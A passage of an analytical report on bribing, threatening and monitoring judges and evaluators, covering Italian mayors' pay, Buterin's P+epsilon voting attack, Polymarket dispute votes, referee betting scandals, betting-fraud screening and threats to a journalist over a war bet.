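Italian law sets mayors' pay by the population of their town. In *Plata y Plomo*, Pulejo and Querubín (2023) used a jump in the scale at 5,000 residents to test what happens when officials have more to lose. Mayors of towns just above the line earned 2,511 euros a month, 28.6% more than the 1,953 euros earned just below it. Other members of the town's executive earned 1,256 euros above the line and 391 below it. A town of 5,100 people is otherwise much like a town of 4,900, so a sudden difference between towns on either side of the line probably comes from the pay.

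The researchers used newspaper reports of threats, arson, assaults and other attacks on officials, which the campaign group Avviso Pubblico collected from 2014 to 2020. According to *Curbing the influence of criminals on public officials* (2026), the American Economic Association's summary of the published version, executives just above the line were 6.3 percentage points more likely to suffer a criminal attack during those years. The spread of the data suggests that only about 5% of towns just below the line had an attack, so the risk roughly doubled. The 6.3-point estimate is uncertain, with a 95% interval of very roughly 1 to 12 points.

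Corruption seems to have fallen at the same time. Pulejo and Querubín couldn't observe bribes, so they looked for suspicious patterns in more than half a million public contracts. Better-paid executives were less likely to price contracts just below the values that trigger closer monitoring. For public works, they invited about 23% more firms to bid, and the winners subcontracted less of the work. Subcontracting is a common way of paying off criminal firms. The differences were larger in public works than in goods and services, as one would expect if they reflect organized crime, which is most active in construction.

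The evidence suggests that higher pay changed how sitting mayors behaved, rather than attracting more honest candidates. Towns that kept the same mayor improved their contracting only after the 2011 census put them in the higher pay band. Mayors who couldn't stand for re-election behaved much like those who could, so the hope of another term doesn't explain the improvement. The simplest explanation is that the bribes were small, typically 2,000 to 3,000 euros and sometimes as little as 50, while the mayor's extra pay came to about 6,700 euros a year. A well-paid mayor needs the money less, so the same bribe counts for less in the inequality. Criminal groups that could no longer buy favours cheaply then turned to violence.

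Other rules that change at 5,000 residents, including gender quotas for council candidates and the experience required of auditors, could also explain the increase in attacks. Pulejo and Querubín have good evidence against most of these explanations. They found no increase in attacks on town councillors, who face the same quotas but get no pay rise, and attacks were already higher before the new auditors arrived. The result also held when they excluded attacks reported by the victims, which suggests that it wasn't due to better-paid officials reporting more attacks. The increase was concentrated among mayors, which fits the pay explanation less well because other executives got a larger rise. Pulejo and Querubín attribute this to mayors' greater power, which is plausible, since there is little point in attacking someone who can't grant the favour.

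The effects of higher pay on both contracts and attacks faded after three years, according to the abstract of the published paper. The attackers were also criminal organizations with experience of violence, so we shouldn't expect an AI company to turn to violence when a bribe fails. But a defence against one kind of pressure can invite another. An evaluator paid too well to bribe may next face a lawsuit or a smear campaign, and needs protection from those as well.

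### Winning a vote with a bribe that nobody collects

Some systems replace the single judge with a crowd of voters and pay those who agree with the majority. The designers hope that each voter will choose the truth because they expect the others to. Economists call such an obvious shared choice a *Schelling point*. In *The P + epsilon Attack* (Buterin, 2015), Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, explained how to defeat this arrangement with a method he credits to Andrew Miller.

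Suppose 101 people vote on a claim that is false. Each earns a reward, P, of 10 for voting with the majority and nothing otherwise. An attacker who wants "true" to win makes a public promise. Anyone who votes "true" will get 11 (P plus a small extra amount, epsilon) if "false" wins. If "true" wins, the attacker pays nothing. One voter's earnings are then:

| | Vote "false" | Vote "true" |
|---|---|---|
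| The majority votes "false" | 10 | 11 (0 without the promise) |
| The majority votes "true" | 0 | 10 |

Voting "true" now pays better in both rows, so even a voter who is sure the attack will fail does better by joining it. Everyone therefore votes "true", "true" wins, and the attacker owes nothing. The attacker still needed 550 in reserve, because if "false" had won, it would have owed the bribe to as many as 50 "true" voters. The bribe costs money only when it fails, which is also why threats were so cheap in the model of Dal Bó and colleagues.

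The attack requires voters to trust the promise. A program on a blockchain can guarantee payment automatically, or the attacker can use an escrow service. The attacker also has to see how each person voted to know whom to pay. And voters have to care mainly about the money. If 51 of the 101 vote truthfully anyway, "false" wins and the attacker has to pay the others.

#### Proposed replies

Buterin considered letting the next round of voting decide who deserved a reward in the current one. An attacker would then have to corrupt the next round too, and the one after that. But if voters expect the attacker to pay up and win in some distant round, they have a reason to cooperate in every earlier round, so corrupting thousands of rounds costs little more than corrupting one.

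Paul Sztorc's simpler idea is to require large deposits from voters. They lose more of the deposit the closer the vote is, and all of it when the result is almost even. With deposits of 1,000, the attacker in the example has to promise each voter more than 1,010 and show reserves of over 50,500, which would put off small attackers. But a successful attack still costs the attacker nothing, and voters who expect it to succeed now stand to lose 1,000 by voting truthfully.

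Voters could also try to exploit the attacker by splitting 51% for the truth and 49% against it, so that the truth wins and the 49% collect the bribe. But each member of the 51% would earn more by switching sides, and once enough of them switched, the attacker would win without paying anything. Buterin thought a cleverer scheme of this kind might work one day, but advised planning for the possibility that none would.

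The same reasoning applies to Bitcoin, where an attacker could promise 25.01 coins to anyone who supported a fraudulent version of the record and lost the usual reward of 25 as a result. He noted that Bitcoin had survived anyway, possibly because enough participants were honest to make attackers doubt they would succeed.

Adding voters doesn't necessarily make a majority more expensive to bribe. *Decentralization Cheapens Corruptive Majority Attacks* (Newman, 2023) analysed bribes to the people who maintain a blockchain and found that a majority can be cheaper to buy when each participant is small. A small participant hardly affects whether an attack succeeds and bears little of the damage if it does, so a small bribe may be enough. A company that paid its raters for agreeing with one another could create a similar weakness.

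### The vote on a Ukrainian minerals deal

Polymarket's disputes go to a vote much like the one Buterin described. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) reports that only about 1.5% of proposed outcomes reach this stage. Holders of the UMA cryptocurrency commit to a secret vote and later reveal it, and those on the wrong side lose some of their tokens. UMA's designers wanted controlling the vote to cost more than anyone could gain from a false result. Unlike the voters in Buterin's example, who have one vote each, UMA holders have one vote per token.

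In March 2025, Polymarket ran a 7-million-dollar bet on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with President Trump before April. Between 24 and 25 March the price of "yes" went from 9% to 100%, and the bet paid out as "yes" although Ukraine had not officially agreed to anything (The Block, *Polymarket says governance attack by UMA whale to hijack a bet's resolution*, 2025). ForkLog (2025) relayed a journalist's report that one holder had cast 5 million tokens through three accounts, about 25% of the votes. According to Cryptonewz (2025), Polymarket accepted that the bet had been settled too soon but denied that this was a market failure and refused refunds.

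Nobody has shown that anyone took a bribe. A large token holder has less need to bribe other voters than a small one does, and may also have bet on the outcome, which would make the judge a party to the case. But a quarter of the votes isn't a majority, so others must have voted the same way. They may have misread the evidence, or they may have feared losing tokens by opposing a large holder. *SoK* (2025), a survey of blockchain-based prediction markets, describes that risk in general terms. Secret voting offers only partial protection, because a large holder can announce its position in advance.

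The motive is also uncertain. The journalist quoted by ForkLog said the holder had profited, but Boorghani's *Polymarket Suffers UMA Governance Attack After Rouge Actor Becomes Top-5 Token Staker* reported that none of the participants seemed to have made much money. UMA's supporters denied that there had been any attack. The case is therefore better evidence that a few holders can dominate such a vote than that someone corrupted this one.

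Voting power has remained concentrated. When *SoK* appeared in October 2025, five accounts controlled 45.6% of the votes, and 13 controlled more than the 65% needed to pass a result. Dina (2026) reports in *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck* that nine holders had half the voting power in June 2026, when a $345 million bet on peace with Iran depended on whether an interim agreement counted as "permanent". A lawsuit that Vigna (2026) covered in *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* alleges that the process is open to manipulation. According to *Whether Is Not When* (2026), token holders were still deciding disputes in the autumn of 2026.

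Kleros, another blockchain system for settling disputes, draws jurors at random, with better odds for those who put down more tokens. *Accord* (2026) explains that each appeal doubles the jury and adds one, so three jurors become seven, then 15, then 31. Someone with a quarter of the tokens has about a 16% chance of filling at least two of three seats, but less than a 1% chance of filling at least 16 of 31. Larger juries also make ordinary bribery more expensive. They help less against Buterin's attack, because Kleros takes tokens from jurors who disagree with the majority and gives them to those who agree. An attacker would have to promise more money to a larger jury, but would still pay nothing if the attack worked.

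## Referees who took money or bet, and the monitoring that followed

Much of the money that corrupts sports referees comes from gambling. A gambler with no interest in either team can profit from a bad call, and a big betting market can provide enough money to overcome a referee's reluctance and fear of punishment. Gamblers may pay for a changed call or for information that other gamblers lack, such as which officials will work a game. Some referees bet without anyone paying them. Referees who leak information or bet may still make every call honestly, but they then have a secret that someone else can exploit.

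### Robert Hoyzer

In 2004 Robert Hoyzer, a referee in his mid-twenties, worked mostly in Germany's second and third divisions. He spent time at Café King, a Berlin bar run by Ante Sapina and his brothers. Sapina bet heavily on football and offered Hoyzer money to fix matches. Hoyzer took 67,000 euros and a television set in all.

On 21 August 2004 Hoyzer refereed a German Cup match between Paderborn, a regional side, and Hamburg, from the top division. Hamburg took a 2–0 lead. Hoyzer sent off a Hamburg striker for protesting and gave Paderborn two highly questionable penalties, though each decision could pass for an ordinary mistake. Paderborn won 4–2.

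The state betting company Oddset noticed unusually heavy bets on Paderborn and told the German football federation (DFB), but nothing came of it. The case became public in January 2005, after four other referees took their suspicions to the DFB. Hoyzer denied everything, then confessed within days and named other people. A Berlin court sentenced him to two years and five months in prison and Ante Sapina to two years and eleven months. The DFB banned Hoyzer for life.

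The DFB then hired a company to watch the odds on its matches and tightened its ban on betting by players and officials. It also began announcing referees only about two days before a match, which leaves a fixer less time to approach them.

### Tim Donaghy

By December 2006, Tim Donaghy, a referee in the National Basketball Association (NBA), the top American league, had been betting on its games through a friend for several years. That month James Battista, a professional gambler, offered him 2,000 dollars for each winner he picked correctly, including in games he refereed. The offer came through Thomas Martino, whom both men knew. The fee later rose to 5,000 dollars, and Donaghy owed nothing for wrong picks.

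Donaghy's picks drew on inside information, such as which referees would work a game and how they got on with particular players. The FBI came across the scheme while investigating the Gambino crime family. Donaghy resigned in July 2007, pleaded guilty in August and received a 15-month sentence. Battista also got 15 months and Martino 12, according to Griffin's *A prelude to my formal analysis of the NBA's Pedowitz Report*.

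The crime Donaghy admitted to was selling information, but the terms of the deal also gave him a reason to fix games. At 5,000 dollars for a correct pick, a referee who could raise a pick's chance of winning from 55% to 65% would gain 500 dollars on average, even if the buyer never asked for a false call.

#### The Pedowitz report

The NBA commissioner, David Stern, hired Lawrence Pedowitz, a former federal prosecutor, to review the league's refereeing. Over 14 months, his team held more than 200 interviews and found no sign that any other referee had bet on NBA games or leaked information to gamblers. But several had broken the league's strict gambling rules in smaller ways. NYU Law's *Pedowitz '72 concludes NBA referee gambling investigation* mentions bets with friends on the golf course and card games in casinos.

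The Washington Times (2008) listed the main recommendations, all of which Stern said the league would adopt:

- an anonymous hotline on which league employees could report gambling and other integrity problems
- a compliance officer
- better education about gambling
- public release of referee assignments

Associated Press' *NBA* (2008) reported that Pedowitz also wanted closer monitoring of games for suspicious activity. The league hired someone to analyse betting patterns for signs of referee bias. Some gambling rules became looser. Pedowitz suggested allowing casino betting in the off-season, which seems sensible, because when many honest referees break a rule, they have a reason to avoid the compliance officer.

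The NBA published referee assignments to everyone, so inside knowledge of them, one of the things Donaghy had sold, became worthless. Germany appointed referees later, which gave fixers less time to find them. A league can do both by appointing referees late and then announcing their names to everyone at once.

#### Whether his calls changed

Pedowitz was guarded in his report about whether Donaghy had intentionally made calls to help a bet, although newspapers reported that he had cleared the league. Prosecutors had said there was no evidence that Donaghy ever did so, and Pedowitz wrote that his team was "unable to contradict the government's conclusion". The court filings also left room for doubt. Griffin points out that Donaghy's plea agreement stated that his financial interest had "compromised his objectivity", and Donaghy later acknowledged that it might have affected his performance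 subconsciously.

Griffin considers the report superficial. Donaghy and Battista both refused to talk to Pedowitz, and the government would not share anything confidential. Only those two men knew in detail how the scheme worked, and Donaghy didn't know how much other people were betting on his picks. Griffin exaggerates when he writes that Pedowitz had only the public record. The team also had the league's data and video, though video of a doubtful foul can't establish why the referee called it.

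"Changed the result" can mean changing who wins the game or who wins the bets. Most basketball bets depend on the *point spread*, the margin by which bookmakers expect the favourite to win. If the spread is six points, a late foul call that cuts the favourite's winning margin from seven points to five makes bets on the favourite lose, even though the favourite still wins the game.

Betting data gave the sceptics more evidence. In 2007 the betting analyst R. J. Bell reported that in Donaghy's last two seasons, the teams in his games scored more points than bookmakers expected 57% of the time, up from 44% in the two seasons before. Bell also found ten games in a row in which heavy betting moved the spread and those bets won. A given run of ten games would come out that way by chance about once in 1,000 times. But with dozens of referees and many possible patterns to look for, at least one honest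 referee's record is likely to contain a streak just as odd.

In a 2019 investigation for ESPN, Scott Eden ran a better test by checking whether Donaghy's foul calls favoured the side that had attracted the heavier betting before the game. They did in 23 of 30 games. If each game were a coin toss, 23 or more would come up about once in 380 tries. The NBA rejected the article (Wells, 2019, *NBA Denies ESPN's Report That Tim Donaghy Fixed Games*). But according to NBC Sports, the league also emphasized that its own investigation had never concluded that Donaghy didn't fix games.

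Eden's result doesn't prove intent. The side that attracts heavy betting may be the better team that night, and better teams may draw more fouls. Still, this seems unlikely to explain so large an imbalance, and Donaghy had a direct financial reason to favour his picks. His calls seem more likely than not to have leaned towards them, whether or not he fully admitted this to himself.

### The Turkish betting case

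On 27 October 2025 the president of the Turkish Football Federation, İbrahim Hacıosmanoğlu, announced that government agencies had found betting accounts in the names of 371 of the country's 571 active referees. Of these, 152 had bet on football. Ten had each bet on more than 10,000 matches over five years, and one had allegedly bet on 18,227, while some had placed a single bet. By the end of the week the federation had banned 149 referees and assistants for eight to twelve months, according to Associated Press' *Turkish soccer federation suspends 149 referees for alleged involvement in betting scandal*, and was still investigating the other three. A Turkish referee banned for more than 45 days can also lose their licence.

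So far as anyone has shown, most of these referees only bet. *Betting scandal involving referees rocks Turkish football* (Yücel, 2025) noted that none of the 152 appeared to have bet on a match they officiated. Their betting could still do harm, because a referee who bets on a colleague's match has a reason to phone that colleague, and one with heavy losses is easier to bribe. But someone who placed one bet years ago poses much less risk than someone who placed thousands, yet the bans ranged only from eight to twelve months.

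In April 2025, prosecutors in Istanbul had opened their own inquiry into more serious conduct. In November, police detained 17 referees and Murat Özkaya, the president of the club Eyüpspor, according to Bianet's *Referees, club president detained as Turkey's betting probe expands to potential match-fixing*. A court jailed eight suspects pending trial, including Özkaya and several referees, and released eleven under supervision. The alleged offences included influencing the outcome of a match and abuse of office. Turkish Minute explained that the second charge applies because Turkish law treats referees as public officials. In December, a court jailed 20 more suspects, including players from the top division. Prosecutors indicted 34 people in February 2026 and sought sentences of four to thirteen years. By June, courts had released several of the best-known defendants from jail while their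 cases continued.

The investigation reached the people in charge of referees on 29 September 2026, when police detained seven senior officials, including Ferhat Gündoğdu, chairman of the federation's Central Referee Board. Xinhua's *Türkiye detains top football refereeing officials in corruption probe* (2026) reported allegations that they had interfered with referees' rankings, match assignments, scores and rules examinations. A court then jailed Gündoğdu and four others, according to TRT Haber's *MHK Başkanı Ferhat Gündoğdu tutuklandı*. On 1 October police also detained Yasin Kol, a top-division referee, and an assistant referee. Haber's *MHK soruşturmasında Yasin Kol ve Göktuğ Hazar Erel hakkında gözaltı kararı* (2026) lists allegations against them that include forgery, abuse of office and breaking the betting law.

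These are accusations, and some of the earlier ones have not held up. Daily Sabah (2025) reported that Zorbay Küçük, one of seven top-division referees on the original list, denied ever betting and filed a complaint for identity theft. In December 2025 police detained him over suspected irregularities in his bank accounts, and prosecutors asked a court to put him under supervision. Yet Anadolu Agency's *"Hakemler dosyası" soruşturmasında, görevli ve eski hakemler müşteki ve tanık olarak ifade*, published in October 2026, lists him among the serving referees who gave statements to the new inquiry. Two players from the Istanbul club Beşiktaş also said someone had used their identities, and the authorities dropped the charges against both.

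The federation's investigation of club officials had an even higher rate of reversals. *Turkish FA Suspends 448 Club Officials for Betting, Trabzonspor's President Among Them* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that the federation provisionally suspended 448 current and former officials in early October 2026. *Scandalo calcioscommesse in Turchia* (Calcio News 24, 2026) reports that about two weeks later its disciplinary commission cleared 301 of them for lack of evidence and banned the other 147 for 45 days. Two thirds is a very high share to clear, even for a process that suspends people before examining their cases, though lack of evidence doesn't prove that all 301 were innocent.

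### What exposed the cases

Routine monitoring did not expose any of these three cases. Colleagues reported Hoyzer, and the FBI found Donaghy while investigating something else. The authorities discovered the Turkish betting by comparing a list of referees with betting companies' records, which a sports federation can't normally see. The inquiry into the Turkish referee board began with witnesses, complainants, expert reports, and telephone and financial records.

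Monitoring was already in place in the first two cases. Oddset gave a warning five months before Hoyzer's colleagues did, but the DFB didn't act on it. The NBA was grading its referees' calls, and Donaghy's grades were good enough for him to work playoff games. Griffin notes that bookmakers, the authorities and the league failed for a significant period to detect Battista's bets on Donaghy's games. A skilled gambler splits his bets among many accounts and bookmakers so that no bookmaker sees the total.

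The DFB's alert system didn't stop Ante Sapina either. In November 2009 prosecutors in the German city of Bochum announced an inquiry into about 200 suspicious matches in nine countries, including 15 in European club competitions. Sapina was again a central figure. Police had learned of the fixing from telephone taps in an organized crime investigation.

Betting alerts have helped to catch some referees. In November 2016 the Ghanaian referee Joseph Lamptey gave South Africa a penalty against Senegal for handball, although the ball had hit the defender's leg. Monitoring companies reported unusual betting on the number of goals. FIFA banned Lamptey for life and had the match replayed. The Court of Arbitration for Sport upheld the ban based on the video and the betting data together. Neither would have been enough alone, because the penalty could have been a mistake and the bets showed only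 that somebody expected goals.

### How the screening works

UEFA has run a betting fraud detection system for European football since 2009. It covers roughly 30,000 matches a season in UEFA's competitions and in the top two divisions and cups of its member countries. Such systems collect odds from hundreds of bookmakers and compare them with the odds a model predicts from the teams' strength, the score and the time left.

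If a winning one-euro bet pays back 2 euros, its decimal odds imply a chance of about 50%, ignoring the bookmaker's profit margin. If it pays back 1.50 euros, they imply about 67%. If a match is goalless after an hour, the chance of three or more goals should fall with every minute that passes without a goal, so the payout on that bet should rise. If the payout falls instead, people are staking a lot of money on goals that look increasingly unlikely. An analyst then looks for an innocent reason, such as a sending-off or an injured goalkeeper, and passes the case on if there isn't one.

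A system that monitors betting markets can detect that someone had inside information, but not what the information was. A leak about a sick striker can move the odds in the same way as a bribed referee. The system also misses bets that are too small to move the market or that are placed with illegal bookmakers who don't share their data. It has little chance of catching referees like those in Turkey who bet small sums on matches that others officiated.

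To screen a referee's calls, reviewers grade each one against the video, and a statistician checks whether the mistakes favour one side more often than chance would explain. Ideally, the statistician checks for mistakes favouring the side that attracted the heavy betting. But a referee works too few games for this to be reliable. Suppose an honest referee's calls lean towards the heavily backed side in 50% of games and a corrupt one's do so in 60%. A test that wrongly flags 5% of honest referees needs about 150 games to catch 80% of the corrupt ones, which is around two seasons' work in the NBA. If the corrupt referee makes biased calls in only one game in five, the overall figure falls to 52%, and the test needs nearly 4,000 games, more than a referee works in a whole career.

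#### False alarms

Even an accurate screen produces mostly false alarms when fixing is rare. As an invented example, suppose that 10 of 10,000 matches are fixed, and that a screen catches 90% of the fixed matches and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. It would flag 9 fixed matches and about 100 honest ones. With a higher threshold for an alert, the screen would raise fewer false alarms but miss more fixed matches.

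| Screen | Fixed matches flagged | Honest matches flagged | Share of alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 90%, wrongly flags 1% | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| Catches 60%, wrongly flags 0.1% | 6 | 10 | 38% |

A better remedy is to follow the first screen with a different kind of check. If a second check is as accurate as the first one in the table and makes its mistakes independently, it leaves about 8 fixed matches and 1 honest one. After a betting alert, the second check could be a review of video of the calls, as it was in Lamptey's case. A second analysis of the same odds would be much less useful, because whatever misled the first would probably mislead the second.

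Testing many referees at once can also make honest ones look suspicious. If all 571 Turkish referees were honest and a statistician tested each with a 5% chance of a false positive, about 29 would look suspicious. Phone records can mislead too. They showed many short calls between Donaghy and another NBA referee, Scott Foster, and media reports suggested that Foster was involved in the gambling. Pedowitz found innocent explanations for the calls and no evidence that Foster had conspired with Donaghy.

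Checking betting accounts avoids much of this, because records show whether an account exists. The remaining errors concern who opened it, and a federation can investigate that before publishing any names. The Turkish federation named the 152 referees a day after its announcement, and Küçük had to answer the accusation in public.

### The Macolin Convention

Federations can't tap telephones or force a bookmaker to hand over its records. The Council of Europe's Convention on the Manipulation of Sports Competitions, usually called the Macolin Convention, addresses that gap. It opened for signature in 2014, came into force in September 2019, and binds only the countries that ratify it.

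The convention defines manipulation as an intentional arrangement, act or omission that improperly alters the result or course of a competition to gain an undue advantage. This covers a referee who changes the margin but not the winner. Countries must be able to punish manipulation under criminal law when it involves coercion, corruption or fraud. Each country also sets up a *national platform*, an office where sports bodies, bookmakers, regulators and the police exchange information. An alert like Oddset's would then reach people outside the federation it embarrasses.

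The rules for sports bodies and bookmakers cover selling information and betting as well as fixing. Countries encourage sports bodies to ban people from betting on competitions they take part in and from misusing inside information, which the convention defines as unpublished information people have because of their position. Sports bodies should also monitor vulnerable competitions, protect people who report suspicions, and appoint referees as late as possible. Bookmakers must report irregular bets.

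Progress has been slow, partly because of a dispute over money. The convention treats a bet as illegal if it isn't allowed where the customer lives. Malta licenses many online bookmakers with customers in other countries, and its objection to this rule delayed ratification by the European Union. A platform can also do little about bets placed with bookmakers in countries that don't cooperate.

### Umpires who know that someone is checking

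Monitoring can improve verdicts even when it catches nobody. *Strike Three* (Parsons, Sulaeman and colleagues, 2011) analyses more than 3.5 million Major League Baseball pitches from 2004 to 2008. If the batter doesn't swing, the umpire calls the pitch a strike, which favours the pitcher, or a ball, which favours the batter. The league checked these calls with a camera system, QuesTec, in 11 of the 30 ballparks. Umpires work in many ballparks, so the researchers could compare calls made with and without the cameras.

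Umpires called slightly fewer strikes when the pitcher was of a different race or ethnicity from their own. The bias appeared mainly in parks without the cameras. It was also weaker in front of large crowds and on pitches that could end the batter's turn, when more people were paying attention to the call. Pitchers seem to have noticed the bias, because when they could expect it they threw more pitches that left the umpire little room for judgment.

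Nobody was paying these umpires to be biased, and many were probably unaware of their bias. The study is therefore relevant to Donaghy's "subconscious" influence, because it suggests that close checking can reduce a bias the judge hasn't noticed. It is weaker evidence about bribery, because a bribed umpire has a reason to keep cheating that an unconsciously biased one lacks, and can save the false calls for pitches so close that the cameras can't show a clear error.

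The league didn't assign the cameras to ballparks at random, but differences between parks can't explain why the bias fell with large crowds and on important pitches. The bias itself is less certain, because Tainsky, Mills and Winfree (2015) found that the result depended heavily on how they set up the statistical model. A small average bias is hard to measure even with millions of decisions, and few organizations that rely on human judges have nearly that many to check.

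## Threats and crowd pressure against referees and reporters

A gambler who can't bribe a judge may try to intimidate one instead. Prediction markets have created more targets, because a bet on a war can depend on a reporter or mapmaker who never agreed to judge it.

### The missile report

On 10 March 2026 an Iranian missile landed in a wooded area near Beit Shemesh, about 500 metres from the nearest homes, and hurt nobody. Fabian, the Times of Israel reporter, wrote that "One missile struck an open area just outside Beit Shemesh". If he was right, "yes" had won the Polymarket bet on whether there would be an Iranian strike that day. Intercepted missiles did not count, and "no" would also win if nobody could confirm a strike within 48 hours, according to *A journalist reported a missile strike. Then came the death threats* (2026), a Washington Post report reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer.

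Fabian's sentence mattered so much because there was little other evidence. The Israeli military's daily summary mentioned no strikes, and bettors on the chat platform Discord suggested that the explosion came from pieces of an intercepted missile. If Fabian had changed "missile" to "debris", the "no" side could have shown the token holders who settle Polymarket's disputes that the reporter whose account best supported "yes" had retracted it. Because "no" won by default, leaving those voters unsure might have been enough.

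The first message, sent later that day, politely asked Fabian to correct his report, claiming that the town council and the ambulance service had corrected theirs. He replied that the military had told him it was a warhead, and that a fragment doesn't normally explode with the force of hundreds of kilograms of explosives. Up to then this was an ordinary argument about facts, but the next day a man calling himself Daniel wrote that Fabian would "gain a good source" by changing the report. Someone then circulated a forged screenshot in which Fabian appeared to agree that the missile had been intercepted, which could have misled other bettors and the voters even if he left his report unchanged. Another bettor offered a journalist at a different outlet a share of his winnings for persuading Fabian to change it.

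The threats began shortly after midnight on Sunday 15 March. A man calling himself Haim wrote that Fabian was about to cost him and others 900,000 dollars, and that they would spend at least as much to "finish" him. He mentioned Fabian's neighbourhood, parents and siblings. He also offered a way to "end this with money in your pocket", combining a bribe with a threat, like the cartels' offer of silver or lead. Later messages counted down the minutes Fabian had left.

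Fabian told the Post that he considered giving in, since the detail hardly mattered to anyone else. He refused because people who had made money this way once would come back with other demands. His reasoning suggests that a judge gains from a reputation for refusing, just as a group that makes threats needs a reputation for carrying them out. He gave evidence to the police, who opened an investigation, and published the messages, which he hoped would deter others. He worried that some journalists might accept a share of the winnings.

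He was probably right about the missile. The video shows a large explosion, and he said the military had verbally confirmed the warhead to him. But a military spokesperson told the Post on 16 March that there was nothing to add, so outsiders couldn't check that part of his evidence.

#### How much money was involved

Published figures for the bet range from 200,000 dollars to 17 million, partly because they measure different things at different times.

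| Reported by | Figure | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| The Philadelphia Inquirer | about $200,000 | Money at stake at the end of 10 March |
| The Philadelphia Inquirer | another $7 million | Bets placed during the dispute that followed |
| Fabian | more than $14 million | Total bets by 16 March |
| Parameter | more than $17 million | Value of the bet, with no date given |

Common Dreams (2026) dates the 14-million figure, and the largest figure, 17 million, comes from Parameter's *Israeli reporter receives death threats over $17M Polymarket Iran strike bet* (2026). Money at stake is what people would win or lose if the bet ended now. Trading volume is usually much higher because it counts a token again each time someone resells it. Some counts also include both the buyer's and the seller's side of each trade, which could explain why 14 million is about twice the Post's total. Nobody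 has confirmed this, and the 17 million may be a later count. Either way, most of the betting took place after Fabian published, when people were in effect betting on how the voters would rule.

Haim's 900,000 dollars may have been a possible payout rather than money he had already spent. Polyguana's *Will Iran strike Israel on March 10?* (2026) recorded a "yes" price of 99.75 cents on 15 March, which would put the price of a "no" token, which pays one dollar if it wins, at about a quarter of a cent. At that price, tokens with a possible payout of 900,000 dollars would have cost about 2,250 dollars, if enough were for sale. Nobody has verified what Haim held, but a nearly hopeless bet at such a price can give someone a strong reason to pressure the one person who could make it win.

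#### What followed

Polymarket condemned the threats, banned the accounts involved and promised to pass their details to the authorities. It did not answer when The Times of Israel asked whether it could help identify the suspects or prevent a repeat. Bloomberg Government's *Polymarket, Kalshi Take On Insider Trading as Scrutiny Grows* (2026) reported that on 23 March Polymarket clarified its rules to forbid betting by people who can influence the outcome. That rule covers a reporter who bets on his own story more clearly than a stranger who threatens a reporter, though Polymarket's terms already prohibited harassment.

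Senator Chris Murphy and Representative Greg Casar, both Democrats, introduced the BETS OFF Act the day after Fabian's article appeared. Murphy called the article a "bone-chilling story", but the bill was mainly a response to suspicious bets on the removal of Venezuela's president and on American strikes on Iran. Several other bills dealt with insider trading on prediction markets. None had become law by June, according to The Block's *CFTC unveils sweeping rule proposal for fast-growing prediction markets*.

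### An edited map of Ukraine

Four months before the threats to Fabian, someone at the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, made a false change to its map of the war in Ukraine. Polymarket was running a bet on whether Russia would capture a road junction in the town of Myrnohrad by the end of 15 November 2025. "Yes" won if the institute's map showed any part of the junction in red, according to the rules reproduced in Struct's *Will Russia capture Myrnohard by November 15*.

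A junction on a map of the Ukraine war turned red, a Polymarket bet on it paid out, and the red was gone by the next morning. Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout* reports that some gamblers stood to profit by up to 33,000%, and that people had put 1.3 million dollars into the market. Struct lists a volume of 289,000 dollars. The larger figure may include bets on the same junction with other deadlines.

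The institute's *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025) confirms an unauthorized edit on the night of 15–16 November and apologizes, but doesn't mention betting. On 18 November the institute removed a researcher's name from its website and from the list of the map's authors. One unnamed source told Responsible Statecraft that the researcher had been fired, which the institute would not confirm. 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting*, which first linked the edit to the bet, reports that the Russian advance was on the map before 10:48 UTC on 15 November, early morning in Washington and many hours before the night the institute gave.

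The map was certainly edited, and the edit was probably connected to the bet, but nobody has publicly shown that the person who made it placed a bet or took money. The gamblers had to pressure Fabian from outside, in messages that he could publish, whereas someone with access to the map could change the verdict quietly. The bet's rules had made the map the only source that counted while it was online. They also said that temporary errors in the map would not count, but the bet paid out before anybody established that there had been one.

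### Referees who faced threats and violence

Threats can drive football referees out of the job. In February 2005 the Swedish referee Anders Frisk sent off Chelsea's striker Didier Drogba in a Champions League match that Barcelona won 2–1. Chelsea's manager, José Mourinho, alleged that Barcelona's coach had visited Frisk's dressing room at half-time. Frisk and his family then received death threats, and he retired in March, aged 42.

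UEFA later banned Mourinho for two matches and fined both him and Chelsea over false statements about the match. The penalties were for the accusation rather than the threats, and they came after Frisk had quit. They may have made other managers more careful about accusing referees, but they couldn't deter supporters from making anonymous threats by phone.

The attack on the Turkish referee Halil Umut Meler was easier to punish because it was televised. On 11 December 2023, Rizespor equalized against Ankaragücü in the 97th minute. After the final whistle, Ankaragücü's president, Faruk Koca, walked onto the pitch and punched Meler in the face, and other men kicked him as he lay on the ground. The Turkish federation stopped all league football for a week. It banned Koca for life, fined the club two million lira and made it play five home matches without spectators. A court later sentenced Koca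 to three years and seven months in prison. Meler returned to refereeing and worked at the 2024 European Championship.

Those severe penalties may well have prevented another punch, but they did not make club presidents accept referees' decisions. On 19 December, the day the league resumed, the president of İstanbulspor ordered his players off the pitch mid-match because he disagreed with the referee.

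### Crowds that make no threats

Most crowds threaten nobody, but they still seem to affect verdicts. A good place to look for this is added time, the minutes a referee adds at the end of each half to make up for injuries, substitutions and other delays. The referee has a lot of freedom over how many to add. A team wants more added time when it is losing by one goal and less when it is winning by one.

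*Favoritism Under Social Pressure* (Garicano, Palacios-Huerta and Prendergast, 2005) studied 750 matches in Spain's top division. Referees added about two minutes of stoppage time when the home team led by a goal, three when the scores were level, and four when the home team trailed by a goal. At a typical rate of 2.7 goals per 90 minutes, two extra minutes give about a 6% chance of another goal by either side, which is small for one match but adds up over a season.

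Some of the extra minutes might be justified if away teams waste more time when they lead, but the pattern remained after the researchers allowed for substitutions and cards, two common causes of delay. They found no such favouritism when a match wasn't close, so referees were not simply giving home teams more time. The favouritism grew after the league raised the reward for a win from two points to three, and it varied with the size and make-up of the crowd. Dohmen (2008), in *The Influence of Social Forces*, found similar favouritism in twelve seasons of German football, and linked the quality of refereeing to how close the spectators sat to the pitch.

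None of this required a corrupt referee. Stadiums with large crowds also tend to have strong home teams, so it is hard to separate the effect of crowd noise from everything else about a big match.

#### Matches in empty stadiums

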